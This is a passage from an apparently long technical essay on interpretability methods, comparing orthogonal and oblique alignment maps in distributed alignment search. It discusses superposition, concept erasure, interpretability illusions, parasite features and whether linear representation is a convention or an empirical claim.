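$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

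These vectors sum to zero, so amounts (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) give the same state, and even a nonlinear decoder cannot distinguish them. The features can be recovered only if they are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

A linear swap fails even with sparse features. Swapping feature 1 exactly requires $Pv_1 = v_1$, $Pv_2 = 0$ and $Pv_3 = 0$. But $v_3 = -v_1 - v_2$, so the first two conditions force $Pv_3 = -v_1$. If the source contains only feature 3 and the base contains nothing, the swap should do nothing, but it moves the base to $-v_1$, the state with amounts (0, 1, 1).

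A small nonlinear map can isolate feature 1 if features 2 and 3 are never active together:

$$\phi(h) = \left(h_1 + \frac{|h_2|}{\sqrt{3}},\ \frac{2h_2}{\sqrt{3}}\right)$$

The first coordinate is the amount of feature 1. A positive second coordinate is the amount of feature 2, and a negative one is minus the amount of feature 3. A base with one unit of feature 3 has coordinates (0, −1), and a source with one unit of feature 1 has coordinates (1, 0). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, −1), which maps back to $v_1 + v_3$, as intended. The map is invertible and needs only two ReLUs. It fails without sparsity because if only features 2 and 3 are active, each with amount 1, the first coordinate is −1 instead of 0.

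So, as with the two-bit code, a network can represent every feature linearly and still have no linear alignment map that works, here because it has too many features.

Scaling the state up doesn't help, because a larger state magnifies the signal and the interference from other features by the same factor, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) explains. Compressed sensing, the classical method for nonlinear recovery, assumes that we know the feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this unrealistic for neural networks and turns to sparse coding, which has to learn the directions from the data in addition to recovering the features.

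How often this matters for DAS depends on the inputs. A feature present in equal amounts in the base and the source cancels in $h_s - h_b$, so a swap only has to ignore the features that vary within the experiment. If the prompts all follow one template, perhaps only a few features vary, and a linear map can separate them even in a layer that stores far more features than dimensions. In the triangle, if feature 3 never varies, reading with $(1, 1/\sqrt{3})$ separates features 1 and 2 exactly. The same map fails on a wider set of prompts in which feature 3 varies, so a linear alignment may depend on the prompts as much as on the network.

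Superposition also weakens the case for oblique maps. The oblique reading vector $(1, 1/\sqrt{3})$ removes all interference from feature 2 but picks up −1 unit for each unit of feature 3. The orthogonal reading, $v_1$, picks up −0.5 from each. Its total squared interference is 0.5, compared with 1 for the oblique reading, and no linear reading can achieve a lower total here. Oblique maps have an advantage when features overlap unevenly.

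### Filters, patterns and erasure

Neuroscientists already knew that the direction that reads a signal can differ from the direction the signal occupies. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned against treating the weights of a linear decoder as a map of where the brain produces a signal. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and another records only the noise. The best decoder subtracts the second sensor from the first, so its weights, or filter, are $u = (1, -1)$. The signal itself appears only in the first sensor, so its pattern is $v = (1, 0)$. Someone who read the decoder's weights as locations would conclude that the second sensor carries the signal too. Haufe and colleagues convert a filter into a pattern with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data:

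$$v = \frac{\Sigma u}{u^\top \Sigma u}$$

The two features at 60° work the same way. If their amounts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $\Sigma$ is proportional to $v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top$, and the formula turns $u_1$ into $v_1$.

*LEACE* (2023) arrives at an oblique projection from a different problem, which is to remove a concept from a hidden state so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the state as little as possible. The paper proves that linear classifiers can't detect a concept exactly when every class has the same average state. For a binary concept, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages. The eraser must remove $\delta$, but we can choose which direction it uses to measure how much to remove. The best choice, leaving out the mean, removes

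$$\delta\, u^\top h, \qquad u = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

This is $vu^\top$ again, with $v = \delta$. The requirement fixes the direction to remove but not the subspace where the result must lie, so the projection need not be orthogonal. Earlier work on erasure assumed it should be, since an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in a given subspace.

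*LEACE* measured the difference in language models by erasing part-of-speech information at the input to every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasure with LEACE raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90). Erasing random directions had no measurable effect. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models, so an experimenter who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech. SAL also lacks a bias term, so the angle of the projection may not explain the whole gap.

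Erasure differs from a swap, but both depend on removing one feature without disturbing the rest. The comparison suggests that features in real language models overlap enough for the choice of projection to matter. However, the covariance of the data may not give the right oblique map for causal abstraction. If features 1 and 2 had equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance between the state and feature 1 would point along $v_1 + 0.5v_2$, and writing in that direction would change both features. DAS trains on the network's outputs and can in principle avoid this if the training swaps include cases where the two features differ independently.

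### The causal inner product

A more basic objection to orthogonal maps is that the angle between two directions may have no meaning. At the last layer, the network's scores depend only on the products $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$ of the state $\lambda$ with the vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$. As with the earlier change of coordinates in the residual stream, we can multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every state by $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of its transpose. This leaves every product the same but can change the angles between states.

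*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rewriting and also shifts all the word vectors by the same constant vector, which doesn't change the softmax output. Two directions at right angles in one version of the model can be 45° apart in another version with identical outputs.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the angles by their meaning. Their causal inner product makes two concepts orthogonal when the concepts are causally separable, meaning that they can vary freely, as the gender and the language of the next word can. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors:

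$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma'$$

In the earlier example, the model measured gender along (1, 0) and language along (1, 1), which are 45° apart. Suppose the covariance and its inverse are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The causal inner product of the two directions is then zero. Multiplying the gender direction by the inverse gives (1, −1), which changes gender without changing language. A map that is orthogonal under the causal inner product is therefore oblique in the model's ordinary coordinates, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, -1)$.

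The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the evidence for this geometry. It reports that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed, along with related shapes in a follow-up paper, occurs "practically everywhere", including where it shouldn't. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway, so finding that two separable concepts are orthogonal is weak evidence for the geometry. The criticism concerns whether this particular inner product captures concepts. It doesn't affect the algebra, which is enough to show that the outputs don't determine the ordinary angles at the last layer.

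Earlier layers are different, because normalisation leaves only rotations as exact symmetries of the residual stream. Rotations preserve angles, so orthogonality is well defined there, though that is no reason to expect features to be orthogonal. Yao and colleagues distinguish versions of the linear representation hypothesis by which representations each version treats as equivalent, and the choice between orthogonal and oblique maps has the same basis.

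### Oblique maps in counting networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland tested the wider class directly. They trained recurrent networks to read 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger token, then produce as many response tokens as there were items. The items and responses are different tokens in one version of the task and the same token in another, the Same-Object task.

The comparison was between two algorithms. The Up-Down program has a single Count, which rises during the items and falls during the responses, and a Phase variable that records which half of the task it is in. The Up-Up program counts the items and responses separately, also tracks the phase, and stops when the two counts match.

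In the GRUs trained on the Same-Object task, IIA was fairly low for both programs with orthogonal maps. Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with $f(h) = X(h + b)$, where $X$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ a constant vector, and IIA rose above 95% for the variables they tested in both programs. They counted a swap as correct only if the network produced every remaining token as predicted, and they scored the maps on swaps held out from training, so memorised training swaps don't explain the result.

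Grant and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that Count equals the number of items minus the number of responses. Suppose a network stores the two counts separately, as (items, responses). The base is (5, 2) and the source is (9, 3), so their Counts are 3 and 6. An oblique map with the coordinates (items − responses, responses) can supply the missing variable, as in the earlier example of a sum that the network hadn't yet computed. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (6, 2), which corresponds to the state (8, 2), and the network produces six more responses, as the Up-Down program predicts. An orthogonal swap along $(1, -1)$ also produces a difference of 6, but the state becomes (6.5, 0.5), which changes the response count to a fraction that no real input has.

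Grant and colleagues call the linear maps "perhaps less diagnostic" of which program fits the network best. They conclude only that an experimenter can recover and control separate Count and Phase variables in the Same-Object networks through a linear map, not that the networks have such variables. The maps fit another program less well, reaching only 72.2% in one kind of GRU and 89.4% in the other.

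The experiment's linear maps have the form $X = (MM^\top + 0.1I)S$, where $M$ is a learned matrix and $S$ is diagonal. As written, this form excludes most rotations. For $k = 1$, it forces the first entry of $u$ times the first entry of $v$ to be at least 1, but for a rotation that product is the square of one entry of a unit vector, so it is at most 1. The two classes therefore share only the swap of a single neuron, and for larger $k$ only swaps of whole groups of neurons. The linear maps still scored higher, but the experiment doesn't show what a search over all invertible matrices would find.

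### What right angles buy

Part of the case for orthogonal maps is numerical stability. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so it always exists and never magnifies its input. A general matrix can become nearly non-invertible during training, which is why Grant and colleagues add $0.1I$ to theirs. Saving computation by avoiding a full matrix is a weaker argument, because an oblique map can avoid one too. It needs two sets of $k$ vectors instead of one, and the inverse of a $k \times k$ matrix to keep the two sets matched.

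Orthogonal swaps also limit the size of the new state. It consists of two perpendicular parts, one from the source and one from the base, so

$$|h'|^2 = |Ph_s|^2 + |(I-P)h_b|^2 \le |h_s|^2 + |h_b|^2$$

Oblique swaps have no such limit. If two unit features are $\theta$ apart in a plane, the vector used to read one without picking up the other has length $1/\sin\theta$, which is 1.15 at 60° and 5.8 at 10°. At 10°, a stray 0.1 in the plane, perpendicular to the feature being read, $v_1$, changes the oblique reading by 0.57 and leaves the orthogonal reading unchanged. If a swap in a transformer produces an unusually long state, normalisation also shrinks everything else that the next layer reads.

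The remaining argument for orthogonal maps is that an oblique search is more likely to find spurious fits. It has twice as many free parameters at the same $k$, and *Parasite Features* found that even a slight extension of rotations could connect features that the network doesn't use together. The counting networks show that two different programs can both fit. The risk of spurious fits is probably the best reason to start with orthogonal maps, but it isn't evidence that networks store variables at right angles. An orthogonal map may fail only because two real variables overlap.

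When an oblique map succeeds where a rotation failed, the length of $u$, with $v$ scaled to length 1, helps to interpret the result. (For larger $k$, the equivalent measure is the largest factor by which $P$ stretches any vector.) If the length is close to 1, as in the 60° example, a moderate overlap between features could explain the improvement. If it is 10 or 20, the map is amplifying small differences between states, and the experimenter needs separate evidence that the network uses those differences when nobody intervenes.

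## When linear maps find variables the network does not use

A high IIA shows that an experimenter can control a network's answer through some subspace, but the network may not use that subspace when nobody intervenes. This can happen even when the alignment map is a rotation, so requiring linearity may not be strict enough.

### A swap that measures one thing and changes another

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem using a linear network that copies its input. For input $x$, the three hidden neurons have values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$.

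- Neuron 1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it.
- Neuron 2 affects the output but is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input.
- Neuron 3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as it should be. Swapping only neuron 1 or only neuron 2 leaves the output at 1. But swapping along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 gives

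$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1)$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap measures the difference between the inputs on neuron 1 and uses it to activate neuron 2. It works for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%, even though neuron 3 keeps its base value throughout.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common in the MLP layers of transformers, because an MLP's output matrix discards most directions in the hidden layer, and activations along some of those directions are likely to vary with the feature.

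### Name positions in GPT-2

They tested this on indirect object identification, the task that Sutter and colleagues used with the Pythia models. Earlier research had traced how the smallest GPT-2 performs this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes almost nothing.

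Makelov and colleagues ran DAS with $k = 1$ in the hidden layer of that MLP and, separately, in the residual stream just after it. Each swap was between two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the percentage by which the swap reduced the difference between the correct name's score and the wrong name's. At 0% the swap has no effect, and above 100% it reverses the model's preference on average. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

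| What they swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the null-space part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Later components together read every direction in the residual stream, so the null space for that column is the set of directions that three of the copying heads do not read.

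The learned direction in the MLP had a large effect, but swapping the whole hidden layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the MLP doesn't pass on the position signal in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names, and still found a direction with an even stronger effect.

The direction in the residual stream looks genuine. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the copying heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 between two random directions. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every update to a token's state passes through it, so the real signal can't bypass the intervention.

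Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part. They suggest that this explains why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, works even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. They show that many ROME edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without the null-space part.

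### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion".

Their main objection is that a good explanation can fail the null-space test. In the copying network, the output reads the hidden state along (0, 2, 1). The direction of neuron 3 splits into a part that the output reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that it ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they use only the part that the output reads, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears. By this test, even the neuron that carries the input looks illusory. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, so it does better on the test than neuron 3.

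The figure of 1.8 comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as a swap along the line that the vector spans, which means scaling the vector to length 1. Both directions then give 5, because the output depends on only one line and both shortened vectors lie on it. With or without the scaling, the test can't identify neuron 3 as the genuine one.

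The copying network doesn't favour one description over the other anyway. Suppose we rotate its hidden layer to these three perpendicular axes:

| Axis | Varies with the input | Affects the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | yes |
| (1, −1, 2) | yes | no |
| (−1, 1, 1) | no | yes |

After the rotation, the "illusory" direction carries the signal, and of the remaining two axes, one is disconnected and one is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are different components. Wu and colleagues think the copying network has two valid abstractions.

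Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 result. The residual stream direction changed the model's answer in 74.8% of swaps, but the MLP direction did so in only 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. The preference measure can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. In their own replication, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups agree on where the position signal is.

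Makelov and colleagues defend their measure because several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. The model's average preference for the correct name is about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the logarithm of that ratio would leave it at roughly 6 to 1. A researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected this alignment despite the large shift.

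The experiment on facts is weaker. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that the matching algorithm just returns the source's answer, and that the direction would probably not work for other facts.

A null-space part doesn't show that an alignment is spurious, since the directions in which states vary need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. But part of the original criticism still holds, because the whole-layer swap and the results with random weights don't depend on the null-space test. They show that a direction can influence the answer from a layer that normally passes on no such signal. The experimenter can claim control over the answer, but would be wrong to claim that the model uses this MLP to track the order of the names.

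### Parasite features

The reply leaves open whether a spurious alignment could also score well on IIA, or occur in the residual stream. *Parasite Features* describes a way both can happen. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and we add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights. This doesn't change the model's behavior. But an alignment map can combine the neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and then swapping gender changes the verb.

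The construction uses two directions in the hidden state.

- A **discriminative direction** separates the inputs by some feature. Every state with the feature lies beyond a positive threshold along it, and every state without the feature lies beyond the matching negative threshold.
- A **steering direction** controls the output. The network gives one answer when the state lies beyond a positive threshold along it, and the other answer beyond the matching negative threshold.

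A parasite feature is an alignment that measures the state along the discriminative direction and moves it along the steering direction, although the network doesn't connect the two. The discriminative direction can lie outside a null space and encode a real feature that the network uses for other tasks, so trained networks should contain many candidates.

For example, let the first coordinate separate masculine subjects (near −1) from feminine ones (near 1), and let the second determine the verb. Below −1 the verb is singular, and above 1 it is plural. All the sentences in the experiment have singular subjects, so their second coordinates lie between −3 and −2. The base is masculine, at (−1, −2.5), and the source is feminine, at (1, −2.5). An oblique swap that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 3) gives

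$$h' = (-1, -2.5) + 2 \cdot (1, 3) = (1, 3.5)$$

so the verb becomes plural. The number 3 in the writing vector is an amplification factor, and the map can choose it freely within limits. It has to be large enough to move the most distant state across both thresholds when the source has the other gender. It also has to be small enough that the variation among sentences of the same gender doesn't move any state across a threshold. If each gender's first coordinate varies by only 0.1, any factor between about 2.1 and 10 works.

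The paper's theorem generalises this. A single-coordinate swap through an invertible linear map can connect any discriminative direction to any steering direction, provided they aren't parallel and the states are sufficiently separated:

$$\frac{\text{gap to the steering threshold}}{\text{spread within a class}} > \frac{\text{largest steering coordinate} + \text{steering threshold}}{2 \times \text{discriminative threshold}}$$

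The left side is the largest factor that keeps same-class swaps harmless, and the right side is the smallest factor that makes the other swaps work. So the condition requires a range of factors that do both, and tight clusters make it easier to satisfy. The proof shows that same-class swaps leave the network's answer unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the network already follows the algorithm on ordinary inputs. A language model doesn't choose verbs by gender, so in that experiment the target for same-gender swaps was no change.

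Rotations can't amplify differences between states, so in the example an orthogonal swap along any single direction moves the second coordinate by at most 1, from −2.5 to −1.5, and the verb stays singular. The theorem for rotations therefore has a stricter condition: the discriminative threshold must exceed the largest steering coordinate plus the steering threshold. It also limits how much states of the same class may vary along both directions together. If the genders were at −5 and 5 instead of −1 and 1, both conditions would hold, and a swap along the diagonal would turn (−5, −2.5) into (0, 2.5), making the verb plural.

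### Gender and verb number in Pythia

The experiments in *Parasite Features* used a class of maps only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies a 2-by-2 invertible matrix to the first two coordinates. The swap replaces only the first of these coordinates.

For Pythia-1b, the researchers wrote sentence openings such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and trained the swap to make the model use plural verbs after feminine subjects. They used 400 training pairs and 50 test pairs, and intervened in the residual stream at the last token of the subject. The larger maps had a strong effect across layers, greatest at layer 4, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent one. Pythia-1b's residual stream therefore contains parasite features, even though Makelov and colleagues had found the residual stream less prone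 to the illusion they described.

Results for other models varied. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds of the intended verb. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with the larger maps and 2.03 with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were 2.46 with the larger maps and 2.53 with rotations, so both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about twelve. The paper does not establish whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium also found parasites, but that seems the most likely explanation, since no sensible mechanism would connect gender to verb number in English.

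Testing on new words doesn't expose the problem. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 8B short reviews of meals and entertainment, and trained the swap to change the predicted sentiment according to the review's topic. On held-out reviews with new nouns and adjectives, it made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The model distinguishes food from entertainment and has a direction that affects sentiment. Both directions generalise to new words, so the false connection between them does too.

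### The carry in two-digit addition

That parasite is harmless because nobody would propose that gender determines verb number. The second task, from the MIB benchmark, is more worrying because its variable, the carry in sums such as 27 + 64, is plausible. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a variable that records whether the ones digits sum to more than 9. If we swap the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, into 27 + 64, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

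Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but the benchmark's rotations couldn't align the carry variable. A rotation followed by a 2-by-2 matrix, trained on 34,400 pairs, could align it, and was most accurate at layer 20 when tested on 1,000 new pairs. A researcher might reasonably conclude that the model stores the carry in a subspace that rotations can't isolate.

The follow-up tests are evidence against this. The researchers removed the whole two-dimensional plane from the residual stream at layer 20 and measured the model's accuracy on ordinary sums.

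| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Removing the plane with the supposed carry | 98.8% |
| Removing a random plane, 10 trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the model took its carry from this plane, removing the plane should have caused many errors, since 45% of sums with random ones digits have a carry. Accuracy drops by at most a few sums in a thousand. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, as the paper acknowledges, so this result alone isn't conclusive.

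They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version reached at least 96.6%. No sensible addition algorithm subtracts 7 when the carry disappears, so this method could connect the carry to almost any change in the answer. Its success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a carry worth 10.

### Looking at the whole plane

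Another test uses the two coordinates that the 2-by-2 matrix acts on. The researchers covered this plane with a grid of points, moved a randomly chosen test prompt to each point, and recorded how the model's output changed. This gave them a map of which parts of the plane produce which answers, and they could mark where real prompts lie on it.

In both parasitic tasks, one diagonal separated the two classes of prompt and the other separated the output regions. All the real prompts lay in the middle, where the output didn't change. As a control, the same class of map was trained on ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, at layer 2 of Pythia-1b. There, prompts lay in the region that produces the verb form matching their subject. The swap's score was 4.3.

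The paper treats the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign of a parasite. The positions of the prompts are probably more reliable, because stretching the plane changes its angles but leaves each point in the same output region. The positions also suggest a simple control, copying both coordinates from the source instead of one. In the gender example, this moves (−1, −2.5) to (1, −2.5), and the verb stays singular. In the agreement control, it should make the verb match the source's subject.

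The whole-layer swap in GPT-2 was the same kind of control, and in both cases swapping a small subspace had an effect that swapping a larger subspace containing it did not. But the result of such a control depends on which larger subspace we choose. In the copying network, swapping neurons 1 and 2 together does nothing, which seems to expose the illusion. However, swapping the plane at right angles to (1, 1, 0), which contains neuron 3, also does nothing, so the control would count against neuron 3 too. The control is more convincing when the network's architecture determines the larger subspace, as it does for a whole MLP layer.

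### States that no input produces

The swapped state (1, 3.5) in the gender example may be divergent, meaning unlike any state in the dataset. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that divergent states are common. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that enough swaps of individual coordinates will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. It also measures divergence for interventions with average differences, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural states than the natural states were from each other.

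Divergence can be harmless. If the later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 2 to 9 produces an unusual state but the same behaviour. More generally, a change that never affects the later layers' output doesn't undermine a claim about that output. Divergence is pernicious when the unusual state activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and that pathway produces the answer the hypothesis predicts. It can also be pernicious when the new state changes behaviour that the experimenter didn't test.

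Whether a divergence undermines a claim depends on what the claim is about. If a swap changes what a middle layer computes but a later layer cancels the change, the divergence undermines a claim about the middle layer but not one about the final answer. Similarly, in the GPT-2 disagreement, the swap supports a claim about control but not a claim about which component normally carries the signal.

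Measuring the distance from natural states won't expose every parasite. If the dataset also contained plural feminine subjects, such as "women", their states would have a first coordinate near 1 and a positive second coordinate. The swapped state for "man" would then be close to natural states. *Parasite Features* notes that the network may reach such a state naturally, but from different inputs.

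This limits a remedy proposed in the divergence paper, a training loss term that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In synthetic tasks, a variant that constrains only the dimensions used for the variable also improved swaps on unfamiliar inputs. The term should discourage maps that push states into empty regions, but it can't rule out a false connection between two ordinary regions.

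### How much protection linearity gives

We can compare the classes of map by what a spurious alignment requires under each theorem.

| Alignment map | What makes a spurious alignment possible |
|---|---|
| Rotation | a direction that separates the feature's values by more than the steering direction's whole range |
| Invertible linear | a direction that separates the feature's values cleanly, and any steering direction |
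| Unrestricted | a distinct hidden state for every input, and some state that produces each answer |

An unrestricted map can look up the feature's value for each input, so the feature doesn't have to correspond to any direction in the network. A linear map reduces the risk of a spurious alignment. The feature must separate the states along a direction and the output must respond to a direction, so only the connection between them can be false. In the carry experiment, rotations did not produce a spurious alignment, but slightly larger maps did.

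But the remaining risk is considerable. If a layer has 20 cleanly separated features and 20 steering directions, an invertible linear map could connect them in up to 400 ways, and the network probably uses only a few. Each false connection could score a high IIA on new inputs. An untrained copy of the network is not much help as a control, because it lacks the learned directions that false connections rely on.

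The control with arbitrary outputs in *CausalGym* (Arora et al.) is more useful here because it resembles the test that changed the sums by 7 instead of 10. If a class of maps connects a feature to implausible outputs as easily as to the predicted one, a high IIA is weak evidence of how the network uses the feature. None of these checks shows that the network lacks the variable, since Llama may still compute a carry and store it in a form that no linear map can isolate.

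## Convention or claim about networks

When rotations fail to find a variable such as the carry, what a researcher can conclude depends on why the search was limited to linear maps. Critics suspect the reason is mostly convenience. Rotations are easy to invert and train, and most researchers knew linear algebra long before they learned about reversible networks. If convenience is the only justification, the restriction assumes how the network encodes its variables, which the experiment was supposed to find out.

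Sutter and colleagues make the charge specific by pairing each class of map with a hypothesis about how networks encode variables. Using identity maps assumes that separate groups of neurons hold the variables, using rotations assumes that linear subspaces do, and using reversible networks allows any encoding. DAS therefore changed the hypothesis when it replaced identity maps with rotations. Sutter and colleagues ask what these methods can teach us about the hypotheses they rely on.

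Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, entity binding, factual recall, game playing, truthfulness and syntax, and remark that all of them assume linear transformations can identify the causal structure "if it is present at all". Under that assumption, a variable that no linear map can find is absent from the network.

The charge is fairer about DAS's failures than about its successes. DAS doesn't guarantee that a linear map will fit, and sometimes none does. But researchers take for granted how to interpret a failure, and the interpretation depends on whether linearity is a convention about the word "implements", an empirical claim about networks, or a working rule kept as long as it helps predict and control them. Suppose DAS searches one layer of the equality network for $Y_1$.

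| Linearity is | If IIA is high | If IIA is low |
|---|---|---|
| a convention | the layer implements the algorithm relative to linear maps | it doesn't relative to linear maps, if the search was thorough, and other maps remain open |
| an empirical claim | the claim holds for $Y_1$ here, if controls rule out a spurious fit | $Y_1$ is missing, or the claim is false for $Y_1$ |
| a working rule | there is a subspace to use for prediction and control | try another layer, variable or class of map |

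### A convention about "implements"

Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation doesn't specify the class of alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues call an algorithm a $\mathcal{V}$-abstraction of a network if it aligns with the network through maps from a class $\mathcal{V}$, and a linear abstraction is one special case. Whether a network implements an algorithm then depends on the class of maps, just as whether something moves depends on the frame of reference. A passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. Similarly, the two-equality algorithm aligns with the third layer of the equality network through reversible networks but not through rotations, and the two results are consistent.

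The choice of class also determines which operations count as setting a variable. In the four-bit circuit, $d_1$ records whether the first two bits match and $d_2$ holds the final answer. We might, for example, want to set "the first pair matches" to False without changing whether the second pair matches.

- On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), we have to change $d_1$ from 1 to 0 and $d_2$ from 1 to 0.
- On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), we have to change $d_1$ from 1 to 0 and $d_2$ from 0 to 1.

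Someone who accepts the nonlinear recoding counts both as the same intervention. No linear map performs both for every source, so this intervention isn't available to someone who accepts only linear maps.

Some definitions require linearity by convention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a network's representation partly by requiring linear maps to and from each layer, and these maps may not lengthen any vector. By definition, a layer wouldn't qualify if only a nonlinear function could recover its contents, whatever experiments showed.

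Restricting alignment maps to linear subspaces can be a bad convention, even though a convention can't be false. Suppose we rewrite a layer that stores a distance and an angle so that each has its own neuron. The new network implements the algorithm relative to linear maps and the original may not, but both use the same two quantities. That counts against the convention if we wanted "implements" to describe what a network computes. The qualifier "relative to linear maps" is also easy to lose. A paper can specify rotations in its methods section and then conclude that the network "doesn't represent" the variable, which is a much stronger claim.

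A variable's location is relative in the same way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and an algorithm can respond alike to matching interventions without this agreement determining where each variable is. The agreement also holds after any invertible recoding of the network, although the variables may then be in quite different places. A claim such as "$Y_1$ is in this subspace" therefore also needs to specify the class of maps.

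### A claim that could be false

As an empirical claim, linearity means that each variable a network uses has a subspace that the other variables do not affect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues formalise the linear representation hypothesis within the theory of causal abstraction, as a condition that a network may or may not satisfy.

The clearest evidence against the claim that networks represent variables linearly would be a variable that a network demonstrably uses and that a small nonlinear map can isolate on new inputs but no linear map can. The small GRUs that store tokens by magnitude come close to this. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that there is no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and according to *Parasite Features*, a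 growing body of such evidence warrants nonlinear maps.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Sutter and colleagues count the circles that Engels and colleagues found as evidence of nonlinear encoding, while Geiger, Harding and Icard count them as linear features with several dimensions. The second usage suits alignment maps better, because a plane isolates a whole circle. *Parasite Features* also cites the MIB benchmark, where rotations failed to align the carry variable. If that failure is the intended evidence, it is weak, because rotations would also fail on a model with no carry variable.

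But the lack of a known example supports linearity less than it seems to, because the studies that Geiger, Harding and Icard list assumed linear maps.

Defenders can also save the claim after a failure by changing the variable. Nanda and colleagues did this for Othello when they asked whose stone it was instead of its colour, and the change was justified because they named the new variable and tested it. If a defender only says that some other linear variable must exist, no result could count against the claim.

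### A rule that has to earn its place

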